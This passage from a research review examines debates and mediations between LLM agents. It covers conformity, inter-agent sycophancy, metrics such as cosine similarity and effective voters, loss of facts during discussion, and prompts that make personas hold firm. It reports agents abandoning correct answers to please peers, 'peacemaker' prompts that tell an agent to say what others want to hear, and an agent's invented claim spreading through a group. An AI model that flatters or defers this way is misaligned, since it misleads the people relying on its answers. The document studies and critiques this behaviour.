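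Bertalanič and Fortuna distinguish three kinds of failure. Agents may adopt the most common answer without checking it, the extra text may distract an agent from correct reasoning, or the final vote may discard a correct answer that at least one agent still holds. The table gives the average share of agents on a team that gave the team's most common answer, and the percentage of problems on which the team's vote was right.

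| Test and model | Agreement, debate | Agreement, alone | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5 | 73.0 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 67.6 | 46.5 | 39.3 | 41.0 |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 42.3 | 55.2 | 20.7 | 48.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 90.1 | 81.7 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6 | 64.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 |
| MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 83.5 | 84.1 | 62.0 | 65.3 |

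Debate made Qwen and Llama agree more without making them more accurate, although Llama's losses in accuracy were small enough to be chance. On arithmetic, Ministral agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time after reading their peers' responses, yet the team agreed less than when its members worked alone. Conformity would have raised agreement, so the extra text seems to have confused the agents. For Qwen, reasoning about unrelated arithmetic problems led to higher accuracy than debate did (63.2% against 58.8%).

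Bertalanič and Fortuna's evidence that sycophancy caused the lost correct answers is weaker than they suggest. They report that agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, but this rate includes agents that would have reached that answer alone, which Hao and colleagues' method subtracts. They also describe the rate as the strongest predictor of how often a vote discarded a correct answer, but in their own results, the model with the lowest rate on each test had the most correct answers discarded. This makes sense because a vote has few other answers to discard when nearly all agents give the same one.

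Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the conformity to preference training, but they did not test versions of the models without it. Their results fit that explanation but do not show that it is correct.

### Unanimous by round twelve

Over a longer debate, the difference between agents that talk to each other and agents that don't can grow very large. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three identical agents on each of three open models. In a comparison condition, the agents had the same number of turns but saw only their own previous response. This table shows how many of the groups that began in disagreement were unanimous at round twelve.

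| Model | With exchange | Without exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.8% | 35.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.5% | 35.4% |

The two studies seem to conflict, because the Korean agents converged almost as much in monologues, where they couldn't see each other's responses, as in debates. One difference is that Batra and colleagues' agents could see the answer they had just given, whereas the Korean agents drifted most when their prompt left out the side they had started on. Having a record of its position may keep an agent from drifting on its own, so that it changes its answer only when others disagree.

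Debate increased agreement among the agents but added little information. When three-round debates began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimously, the group settled on the initial majority's answer 73 to 83% of the time. Debate raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point over the agents' initial vote. It also raised the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with reflection alone.

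Batra and colleagues express this as a number of effective voters. A majority vote corrects errors best when the voters make different mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong, then

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Three agents count as three effective voters when their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), two when the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.25, and one when they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the agents initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left only 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without exchange, so a report that "all three agreed" would be hardly stronger evidence than a single agent's answer.

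The transcripts may not show why the agents changed their answers. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents right after they had read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Depending on the model, 49 to 65% of the changes made during debate already appeared in these immediate answers, compared with 13 to 35% of the changes agents made alone. In much of the reasoning that followed, the model was therefore explaining a choice it was already likely to make.

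On questions about values, the reasoning in a peer's message still accounted for about two-thirds or more of its influence, and the bare answer accounted for the rest. Relabelling a peer's response as the agent's own, without changing the text, also increased its influence. This agrees with the Korean experiment, in which agents followed an argument most often when it appeared to be their own last turn.

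### Sycophancy or uneven persuasion

Agents could also converge because they accept some opinions more readily than others. Cau and Pansanella's *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (*EPJ Data Science*, 2025) offers this explanation for why simulated groups tend to end up agreeing with whatever statement they discuss. Agents were more likely to accept an opinion if it was more favourable to the statement than their own. They did not accept every opinion they met, nor did they listen only to opinions close to their own.

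Suppose the statement is "The street needs the new building." On this account, a tenants' persona that opposes it will move toward the developer's persona more readily than the reverse. If the statement were "The street should stay as it is," the developer's persona would move more readily. A tendency to please whoever is speaking would not favour either side in this way.

Cau and Pansanella found that agents often produced logical fallacies, particularly irrelevant arguments and appeals to credibility, and that these helped change other agents' opinions. Hao and colleagues had a similar result with plausible but false explanations, so an agent may persuade others without having the better argument.

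The disagreement with the sycophancy account is partly about what to call the behavior. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same study, suggested that the inclination toward agreement "may indicate sycophantic tendencies". An agent that readily agrees with a statement is still agreeable, even if it isn't deferring to a particular speaker.

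Following the majority and leaning toward agreement also predict different outcomes when most agents reject a statement. If agents follow the majority, the group should reject the statement. If they lean toward agreement, a minority that supports it could win. Batra and colleagues' debates usually ended with the initial majority's answer, but this doesn't show which tendency is stronger, because their agents were copies of one model. The majority's answer was often the one the model favoured anyway, so each agent's own preference and the pressure from its peers would have pushed it toward the same answer.

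Several tendencies can also affect agents' answers at once. In *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Cisneros-Velarde (2025) had agents exchange opinions on whether to give something full, partial or no funding. He identifies tendencies to seek consensus with the other agent, to be cautious about committing money, and to consider ethical concerns. If two agents settle on partial funding, the outcome alone doesn't show whether they compromised or were both being cautious.

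Most of Nogueira and colleagues' assistants sided with both supporters and opponents of the same claim, which seems to contradict Cau and Pansanella's findings. But those assistants were responding to a user and had no assigned opinion, while Cau and Pansanella's agents were discussing a statement with each other. A model could defer to users and still be selective among agents. Neither experiment tested the same model in both situations, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from whether a model is responding to a user or to other agents.

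### Questions without a right answer

Most of these tasks have right answers, and none of the agents in the experiments by Hao, Bertalanič, Batra and their co-authors represented a stakeholder. As with the card task, their rates therefore can't be applied to disputes about what people want. A tenants' persona might give way more or less often than 29% of the time.

Batra and colleagues' benchmark comes closer, because 700 of its 2,400 questions have no reference answer. These include policy questions, such as whether legislators should have term limits, and moral trade-offs, such as whether a school should group pupils by ability if that raises average results but widens the gap between the strongest and weakest. With Qwen, debate raised the rate of unanimity by 37 percentage points on moral trade-offs and 34 on public policy, more than on any other kind of question. On questions where the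 moral answer was meant to be clear, the agents already agreed before the debate, and unanimity barely rose.

So exchanges between agents had the greatest effect on agreement where nobody could check the result. The agents still had no roles, and no human groups answered the same questions, so this agreement isn't necessarily false. But the finding does suggest that the low adoption rates on some factual tests would be a poor guide to debates about values.

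Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) study stakeholder debates, including debates about city planning, in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*. Since agreement in such debates can come from imitation or from one agent's dominance, they score the process as well as the outcome. One score measures how unevenly influence is spread among the agents, and another is low when most of the convergence happens in a single round. These scores matched human judgments of debates better than consensus did.

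Their measure of responsiveness doesn't separate changes prompted by other agents from changes an agent would have made alone, which is the problem Hao and colleagues' extra run was designed to solve. An agent scores higher when its position moves closer to the average of the others' previous positions, and higher still if its reasoning is good. For example, the tenants' persona might start at −2, strongly opposed to the plan, while the other personas average +1. If it moves to 0 and gives a good reason, it scores as responsive, even if it would have made the same move alone.

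## Mediators, moderators and the compromise text

The agents in those debates answered each other directly. Many simulated negotiations add a mediator, who drafts a text that the parties can accept or reject. A moderator or facilitator does less, mainly guiding the discussion. The mediator can also be another persona, like the "synthesis persona" in a small, unreviewed role-play about Jerusalem. That single example doesn't show how mediators affect agreement in general.

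When the mediator and the parties run on the same model, the parties may accept a draft too easily. They may defer to the mediator's role, since preference training favours agreeable answers. Or the draft may be the kind of text the model writes anyway, so every persona finds it reasonable whoever proposed it. The evidence on both explanations is mostly indirect, and some of it counts against deference. In the Korean experiment, agents followed an argument less often when it was labelled as an "expert" view than when it had no label.

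### A similarity of 0.88

Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, had pairs of agents debate 362 topics from Change My View, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In each pair, an "evidence-driven analyst" with truth as its goal debated a "values-focused ethicist" with persuasion as its goal. Both ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and a neutral third agent moderated. The average similarity of the debaters' final statements was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, where 1 is the maximum. Nobody had told the agents to agree, and Reza concludes that they have a robust tendency to seek consensus.

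The score is a cosine similarity. A program first turns each statement into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the products. The sum is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

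Two opposed statements on one topic can also score high. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first for how much a statement is about the street plan and the second for whether it supports the plan. "The council should approve the plan" might then be (4, 1), and "The council should reject the plan" (4, −1). Their similarity is (16 − 1) / 17, or 0.88, which is the average Reza's debaters reached. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such neat meanings, and embedding programs differ in how much weight they give to a speaker's position.

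So the figure needs a baseline, such as the similarity between statements that two agents write for opposite sides without talking to each other. Reza gives none. The paper presents one debate, on whether film critics judge films by ideology, as an example of polarisation, yet the debate's final statements scored 0.770. Reza also reports that contentious topics made no significant difference, but the test compared the spread of the scores, not their level.

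In some debates, the moderator and the other debater may have had little effect. In a debate about a racist claim about Detroit, nearly all the change in the agents' positions came in the first round, and they finished at 0.993. Most assistants reject such a claim when asked directly, so two agents running on one model could be expected to reach the same position.

A second experiment is more informative about moderators. Two "contrarian" debaters running on gpt-oss-20b debated 100 topics for five rounds. With a neutral moderator, their final scores varied widely, and many lay between 0.3 and 0.7, so the measure registers some differences. With a moderator that Reza instructed to build consensus, low scores were rarer, and the most common scores were between 0.8 and 0.95.

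This moderator evidently changed what the debaters wrote at the end. It is harder to tell whether it changed their positions, because an agent asked about common ground will write about common ground. The debaters rated their own confidence at about 0.78 out of 1 under both moderators, which Reza takes as a sign that the moderator affected the conversation but not their reasoning. But, as Reza acknowledges, a model's rating of its own confidence is weak evidence about its reasoning.

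### Over 14,000 simulated mediations

A moderator's influence is easier to follow when the parties have to accept or reject a written settlement. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system called AgentMediation from 330 civil disputes in a database that China's Supreme People's Court released. They used it to run more than 14,000 mediations.

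Each mediation begins with a brief that everyone reads. The parties state their claims, and the mediator receives the established facts and drafts a proposal with its legal basis. After up to five rounds of bargaining, the mediator writes a final solution. Each party answers "accept", "uncertain" or "reject", and the mediation succeeds only if all accept. Chen and colleagues could give a party one of five strategies from a standard questionnaire on how people handle conflict. For instance, a competing party puts its own interests first, while an accommodating party puts others' first.

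In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V3 played the mediator and the parties. It also judged each full mediation, scoring how far the parties had converged (consensus). The parties rated their own satisfaction. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The table shows the results when every party used the same strategy.

| Strategy | Successful mediations | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 82% | 54.8 | 71.0 |
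| Collaborating | 99% | 61.1 | 76.3 |
| Compromising | 99% | 58.7 | 75.3 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.4 | 75.5 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 44.7 | 60.8 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.0 | 33.0 |

Agents don't always defer to a mediator that runs on the same model. A single competing party, chosen at random, lowered the success rate to 29%. When Chen and colleagues gave the parties no strategy but rewrote the briefs to stress someone's misconduct, only 36% of mediations succeeded. With the original briefs and no instruction to resist, however, all the parties accepted the mediator's solution about four times in five. The records leave out the original talks for privacy, so they can't be used to judge whether that is too often.

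The accommodating parties reached nearly the highest consensus score, yet they were slightly less satisfied than parties with no strategy. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, in which parties agree outwardly while their own wishes go unmet. Satisfaction was 22 points below consensus for accommodating parties, but it was also about 15 to 17 points below under every other strategy except competing, so only about six points of the gap are specific to accommodating. An agent told to put others first may also report low satisfaction because that fits the role.

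Even so, the result is a reason to ask each persona how good a deal is for its side as well as whether it accepts, because acceptances alone would show almost no difference between the accommodating groups and the collaborating ones.

The scores are only moderately reliable. Chen and colleagues compared the model's ratings with those of legal experts on 50 cases for each measure. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52 for consensus and 0.36 for satisfaction. The experts also hardly agreed with each other on satisfaction.

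Legal experts also reconstructed 20 of the mediations, and other experts compared these versions with the simulated ones. The two were tied on most points, but where they differed, the simulations often did better. The evaluators judged that the simulated parties communicated more effectively in 50% of cases and the reconstructed parties in 5%. Effective communication is useful in a training exercise, but people in a dispute often communicate badly, and a persona that communicates too well may settle where they would not. The experts also wrote their reconstructions from the same case descriptions the simulations used, so even a perfect match would not prove that the simulations resemble what the real parties said.

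### Separating deference from a good draft

Every group in Chen and colleagues' main comparisons had a mediator, so the results can't show how much agreement the mediator added. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) included talks without one. It used six scenarios from negotiation training materials at Harvard Law School, including one in which a drug company and a health insurer are deadlocked over a contract. Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, each with a ranked list of preferences.

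A generic mediator used two simple prompts to decide when and how to step in. A "socially intelligent" mediator first looked for problems such as misunderstanding or anger, then considered three ways of intervening and chose the most promising. GPT-4.1 inferred the parties' positions from each message and scored their agreement. Among competing parties, agreement rose by 7.01 percentage points between the first ten turns and the last ten with the generic mediator, and by 10.65 with the socially intelligent one. Competing parties also benefited most from having a mediator.

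In the main results, the mediator and the judge both ran on GPT-4.1, while the parties did not, so the judge might favour settlements framed the way GPT-4.1 frames them. The gains need not come from deference, because a mediator that identifies a misunderstanding and proposes better terms should also produce more agreement among people.

A clean test would change only the proposal's stated author. Agents at the same point in the same negotiation would read the same draft, attributed to the mediator, to another party, or to no one. If the tenants' persona accepted the draft 60% of the time from the mediator and 45% from the shopkeepers, the 15-point difference would be the effect of the mediator's role. The Korean study already compared sources in this way, but it did not include a mediator.

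The test would also need a run in which the agents reconsider without seeing any draft, because many change their answers when asked a second time. The researcher could have another model write half of the drafts, and vary the named author separately, to find out whether sharing a model matters. Some drafts should leave a party worse off than no deal, as in Ali's bargaining game with known payoffs. A persona that accepts such a draft from the mediator but refuses it from everyone else is deferring to the mediator.

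### Real disputants walk away

Simulated parties may be more or less willing to settle than people are, even before a mediator says anything. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated parties with people in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer ordered the jersey for a terminally ill nephew and says it is the wrong one. The seller disagrees, and each has posted a nasty review of the other. They can bargain over a refund, the reviews and apologies, or walk away.

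Kwon and colleagues used 248 conversations between people, and simulated another 250 with each of four models. They gave the agents personality profiles and priorities that matched the distribution among the human participants. The table's last column shows the average difference between the two sides' outcome scores.

| | Walked away | Rounds | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 5.5 | 33.9 |
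| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 7.3 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 8.3 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 6.6 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 11.6 | 13.5 |

Some models settled too readily and others not readily enough, so no single correction would work for all of them. Claude's mix of tactics, such as making concessions, citing rules and issuing threats, was by far the closest to people's, and its deals were about as lopsided as theirs. Its agents also expressed the most anger of any model, well above the human level. Yet every conversation ended in a deal, and a researcher who checked the transcripts only for realistic tactics would have missed that the agents never used their right to leave.

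The people in this comparison were also role-playing, with no jersey or money of their own at stake, so real disputes might end in more walk-outs. The personality profiles may not have helped much either. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, a later study of three models, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues found that personality affected conflict differently in simulated and human disputes. If an "agreeable" agent doesn't give way where an agreeable person would, matching their personalities won't produce matching settlements.

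### A facilitator that changes the decision but not the agreement

A facilitator can also influence a human group's decision without making its members agree more. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three divide a real donation budget among charities. Across two experiments, 879 participants, counting a few people who took part twice, distributed $7,200. In each of three rounds, participants individually proposed a split among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes and proposed a split again. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final donations.

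In the first experiment, 68 groups had facilitators running on three different models. In the second, 225 groups had a different arrangement in each round: no facilitator, one that summarised the discussion, or one that stepped in when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons. Both facilitators in the second experiment ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Consensus did not increase significantly in either experiment. It had little room to increase, since the median score after discussion was already 100 out of 100. A task with sharper conflicts might have given a different result, so these experiments can't rule out that facilitators help people agree.

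The facilitators did affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points smaller in groups with the problem-detecting facilitator, and 3.8 points smaller in groups with the summarising one, than in groups with no facilitator. Shifts were generally larger for charities whose allocations varied more from person to person. In the transcripts, facilitators often repeated an unusual proposal in tidy form, and Parisi and colleagues suggest that this gave it extra weight. They treat the analysis as exploratory because they had designed the experiments to measure consensus. Even so, a researcher who simulates negotiations and compares only the rates of agreement with and without a mediator could miss the mediator's influence entirely.

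Participants generally preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the measurements don't support this. The average rating for feeling heard was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. With a facilitator, the three members' shares of the conversation were no more equal, and together they wrote slightly fewer messages. In the first experiment, participants preferred the Gemini and GPT facilitators to Claude Haiku, although those two wrote about five times as many words as the three people combined.

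Parisi and colleagues also state that participants trusted the process more when a facilitator steered it. The survey questions they list cover comfort, productivity and willingness to use a facilitator again, but not trust, so participants' preference for a facilitator is better supported than the claim about trust. Participants' approval was a poor guide to what the facilitator had done. In an all-persona negotiation, a model also generates the approval, so it is unlikely to be a better guide.

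### What disappears on the way to agreement

A summary can steer a discussion through what it repeats and what it omits. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which facts survive as agents discuss a question. In one example, about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), the agents began with distinct evidence and qualifications and ended with a general consensus that left out much of both.

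The main test used 710 moral dilemmas from the online forum "Am I the Asshole?" and 1,044 news stories on contested issues. GPT-5 broke each case into short factual statements, about 12 to 16 on average, and marked as critical those that could affect the answer. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position, yes or no, then took part in three rounds of discussion. After every round, GPT-5 checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

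The table shows the percentage of critical facts from the news stories that at least one agent still mentioned when every agent read all the others' output.

| Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9 | 43.5 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.9 | 72.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 92.4 | 80.0 | 71.5 |

Losses were smaller on the moral dilemmas, where 46.5 to 78.3% of critical facts survived. Over the same rounds, GPT-4.1's agents moved toward a shared answer. Wan and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is highest when a group is evenly divided and zero when it is unanimous:

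entropy = −p log p − (1 − p) log (1 − p)

Here p is the share of agents that answer yes. With base-2 logarithms, an even split scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.81, and full agreement scores 0.

Part of the loss comes from the instructions. Under the first prompt, agents had to mention all their facts, while under later ones they had to keep the facts "as much as possible" in a single paragraph. GPT-4.1 also tends to write short summaries, which may be why it lost the most. But when its agents revised their messages alone for three rounds, the share of critical facts they kept from the news stories fell by only 19.2 percentage points, compared with 67.8 in discussion, so most of the loss comes from reading and answering other agents.

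The figures for individual agents look even worse, but they also count newly learned facts against an agent. In a dilemma about a boyfriend who hasn't renewed his passport before a holiday, one agent began with six facts and later mentioned three, two of its own and one new. Wan and colleagues divide the number of facts on both lists by the number on either list, which gives two out of seven, or 28.6%. An agent that kept all six facts and learned one more would score 86%, even though it had forgotten nothing.

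The wording of that agent's messages shows the change more clearly. In its first post, the agent wrote that the passport had expired in May 2018 and that the couple had argued about it. Two rounds later, it left out both details and wrote that "relationships ideally balance support with accountability". Hardly anyone on either side would object to that sentence, but it doesn't settle whether the girlfriend should remind him again.

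GPT-5 also judged whether the surviving facts would seriously mislead a reader about the case. By the third round, the facts that at least one agent still mentioned would do so in 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. For the facts that every agent mentioned, the rate was around 90% or higher from the first round on. These are a model's judgments, and a short list will often look incomplete next to the full one. Still, a mediator looking for common ground is likely to put the facts that everyone mentions in a draft.

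The group's final majority matched the answer the model gave on its own in 59 to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the type of question and who could read whose messages. Chance alone would produce a match half of the time on a yes-or-no question, so the bias toward the model's own answer is real but moderate. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but did little to preserve the facts, so a group can lose evidence even while its members still disagree.

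False information can also enter the shared account. When one GPT-4.1 agent argued from an invented claim and the facts needed to refute it were spread among the other agents, the claim appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs. GPT-4.1 had recognised every such claim as false when it could read the original article. Similarly, a developer's persona that misstates the law could introduce that error into a mediator's draft if the tenants' persona has stopped mentioning the clause that contradicts it.

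The losses that Wan and colleagues measured suggest how a compromise text can win assent too easily, although their agents had no mediator and signed no settlement. Suppose the tenants' persona objects that the developer has promised them new flats without fixing the rent. After a few rounds, the mediator proposes: "The street will get new homes, and current tenants will be treated fairly." Both personas can accept this, the developer's because it commits the developer to very little and the tenants' because nothing in it is against their interests. Both would have answered differently if the draft had named a rent.

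The consensus on the plan can be false even though each persona may be in character when it agrees to the sentence. A mediator could guard against this by keeping a list of the opening objections and asking about each one again before declaring agreement. Wan and colleagues suggest similar safeguards, including a shared record of evidence, but haven't tested them. In the street dispute, the mediator would return to the question of rent, and the tenants' persona would have to accept or refuse a figure.

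## Instructing personas to hold their ground and sampling for variety

A persona representing tenants may still give way too easily when it has to accept or refuse a rent. The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to stand firm. A planner can also ask the model for several possible replies, since the first is likely to be the most typical. Both methods use a single model, and both can make a panel look more divided. But the positions also have to match those of the real parties, and a method can keep positions apart without achieving this.

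In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. They found the agents relatively "agreeable", perhaps because of training on instructions and human preferences, but a small change to the prompt made them agree more slowly. One prompt asked for an updated answer "based off the opinion of other agents", while the other asked agents to use those opinions "as additional advice". Du and colleagues describe the second as making agents more "stubborn", although neither prompt told agents to stand firm. The second prompt led to longer debates and better final answers.

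It is less certain that debate helps at all. Debate clearly beat a majority vote on arithmetic (81.8% against 69.0%), but the difference on 100 school maths problems was within the margin of error. Batra and colleagues cite later work that attributes most of the gains reported for debate to voting.

Du and colleagues also noticed that agents were very hard to persuade when all the copies had given the same answer at the start, and easy to persuade when the copies had differed. They suggest using ease of persuasion to measure how confident the model is of a fact. If personas behave the same way, a tenants' persona will hold firm on the points where the model is confident, rather than on the points where real tenants would because they have the most to lose.

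### From peacemaker to troublemaker

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested a scale of instructions. They define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement, where an agent puts harmony ahead of its job in the debate. A debater's job is to keep an accurate position when others disagree, and a judge's is to assess the arguments independently. This definition would also fit a tenants' persona that drops the tenants' demands to keep the peace. However, all the test questions had right answers. The tests used 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and the validation set of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

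The scale has eight levels, each with its own prompt. At level 8, the "peacemaker" agrees with the other agents and tells them "what they want to hear". At level 5, the agent looks for common ground while staying generally accurate. The level 1 "troublemaker" is less combative than its name suggests, since its prompt only puts accuracy and honesty first and adds, "Do not adjust your views simply to please others."

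Two or three agents, running on Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3-70B or both, debated for five rounds. In some debates, a judge then chose one debater's answer. Yao and colleagues took the debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent was right, and calculated

disagreement collapse rate = debates that did not end in agreement on the right answer / all such debates

The table shows the percentages for MMLU-Pro before the researchers added any of the eight prompts.

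| Agents | One agent alone, accuracy | Debate, accuracy | Debate, collapse | With judge, accuracy | With judge, collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5 | 66.6 | 62.7 | 71.1 | 45.8 |
| Two Llama | 62.9 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 36.8 |
| Three Qwen | 66.5 | 72.1 | 31.7 | 72.8 | 36.4 |
| Three Llama | 62.9 | 65.2 | 36.6 | 66.3 | 31.3 |

Without a judge, the "collapse" rate includes debates that ended in disagreement as well as those in which agents agreed too soon, so two debaters who both stood firm for five rounds count as a collapse. Despite its name, the rate is therefore a poor measure of early agreement, and a tenant and a developer who had good reason not to settle would score badly on it. With a judge, the rate is how often the judge chose a wrong answer when a right one was available, so the two collapse columns measure different things.

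Yao and colleagues also measured how often agents abandoned a correct answer, and had GPT-5-mini score how much the agents echoed the others, from 0 to 100. The two measures correlated at 0.90 on CommonsenseQA, which they take as a sign that sycophancy causes the collapse. Part of that correlation is built in, because the scoring instructions count it as sycophantic when an agent changes its answer to match others without independent reasoning.

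Changing the agents' prompts is a better test of cause. For pairs of debaters, Yao and colleagues tried every combination of the eight levels and no instruction. These are the accuracies on CommonsenseQA, where Qwen alone scored 85.50%:

| Debaters | No instruction | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 83.62% | 81.98% | 83.87% |
| Qwen and Llama | 81.00% | 78.95% | 82.06% |

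The Qwen pair did worst when both were peacemakers. The Qwen and Llama pair did best when both were troublemakers, but a group of one Llama and two Qwen agents did best when it combined a peacemaker with troublemakers. Yao and colleagues recommend such mixes because an agent that is wrong has to be able to switch to a better answer.

The gains were very small when both debaters ran on one model. The best of 45 combinations scored only a quarter of a percentage point higher than using no instruction, and it did worse than one Qwen agent answering alone. It would probably do less well on new questions, because it was picked for having the highest score on these. The prompts mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations of Llama and Qwen were 5.9 points apart.

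The judge's instructions had little effect on accuracy, which stayed at about 86 to 87% on CommonsenseQA even when the prompt made pleasing the debaters the judge's main goal. This may be partly because the judge had to pick one debater's answer, so it couldn't please two who disagreed. A mediator who drafts a compromise can try to please both.

Yao and colleagues also advise stopping after two or three exchanges, because agents echoed each other more in later rounds. Stopping then would have done little to prevent the change in the simulated Republicans' views, which shifted most in the first round.

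### When a refusal is evidence

Stronger instructions do reduce agreement between agents. The "competing" parties in the simulated mediations settled only 11% of the time. But when an agent has been instructed not to compromise, its refusal is not evidence of how the real party would behave.

Suppose a planner thinks real tenants are equally likely to accept or refuse an offer. The tenants' persona refuses 60% of the offers that real tenants would refuse and 20% of those they would accept. If it refuses this offer, the chance that real tenants would refuse rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the planner instead instructs the persona never to accept, it refuses every offer, so its refusal leaves the chance at 50%. A persona that accepts everything is uninformative for the same reason, so instructing a persona to disagree can produce answers as artificial as those of one that agrees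 too easily.

An instruction can instead state what would justify changing position. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), one agent keeps its answer unless it finds "a genuine logical error" in its own reasoning. A tenants' persona could refuse any plan that doesn't cap the rent at a stated figure. Its answer would then depend on the offer, which is better than blanket refusal or the prompt for independence that blocked corrections along with errors. But the figure has to come from the tenants. If the model made it up, the persona will consistently defend an invented demand, just as the Korean agents kept to a restated side whether or not it was their own.

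### Devil's advocates

A planner can also appoint one agent to object. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes such a prompt for a group choosing between job applicants. The model identifies the group's current favourite, picks a rival candidate and argues for that candidate in at most 75 words. This devil's advocate has no preference of its own, so if the group switched to the rival, the same prompt would make it argue against the candidate it had just defended.

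Such objections may still help people think. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people assigned to play devil's advocate struggled to argue for views they didn't hold. It also cites an experiment in which a language model in that role could improve a group's decisions under the right conditions. A model may well write a more convincing objection than a reluctant colleague, but a tenant might not raise the same one.

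In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had personas that all ran on one model draft a constitution for a community of AI agents. The personas were an Idealist, a Pragmatist, a Libertarian, a Communitarian and a digital-rights expert, with a neutral secretary. Some of the 40 sessions also included the Hegemon, an adversary instructed to oppose the others. About six themes appeared in all or most sessions, and the clauses on them drew almost no dissent except from the Hegemon.

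The Libertarian and the Communitarian therefore mostly agreed on these themes, and the split votes came from a character assigned to oppose. Some of that agreement may be harmless, since the themes included basic protections such as fair procedures. Ricaud and Galushko also report failures such as sycophancy and personas breaking character, so even an assigned opponent needs checking. No human assembly drafted a constitution for comparison.

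*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes prompts for two kinds of dissenting agent in a human group chat. One plays devil's advocate about the choice of a supplier. The other receives confidential comments from junior employees about a promotion and paraphrases them as its own opinion. The second agent's objections come from people who hold them, although its instruction to present them "gently" could weaken a strong complaint. In the street dispute, this kind of agent could present a tenant's comments without identifying the tenant.

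### Private first answers and anonymous turns

The party debates and the Korean study used private first answers to track who changed position. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) uses them to study pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately reject a policy but go along with it because they think everyone else accepts it. Each agent first gives its true opinion after being assured that nobody else can see it. After two rounds of group discussion, a message appears from someone who admits to serious doubts, and the researchers watch whether other dissenters speak up.

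The private answers reveal concessions, but they don't show that the opening positions are right. The researchers in that experiment had assigned the beliefs, so the first question mainly checked that the agents kept to them. When no belief is assigned, a private answer is whatever the model generates, as with the Korean personas, whose first answers were nearly unanimous.

Whether an agent holds its ground also depends on whether it can still see its first answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) confronted agents with scripted peers who all asserted the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when that answer was hidden.

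Ni and Zou also examined the internal activity of four models as they answered, looking for the "bridge", an intermediate fact on which the original answer rested. When the agents' earlier answers were hidden, agents that gave in still represented the bridge to some extent in all four models, so stated consensus can overstate how far agents agree. A similar test might one day detect a persona that concedes in words only. But the bridge in this experiment came from the model's own knowledge, and the opinion hidden behind a tenants' persona could just as well be the model's as the tenants'.

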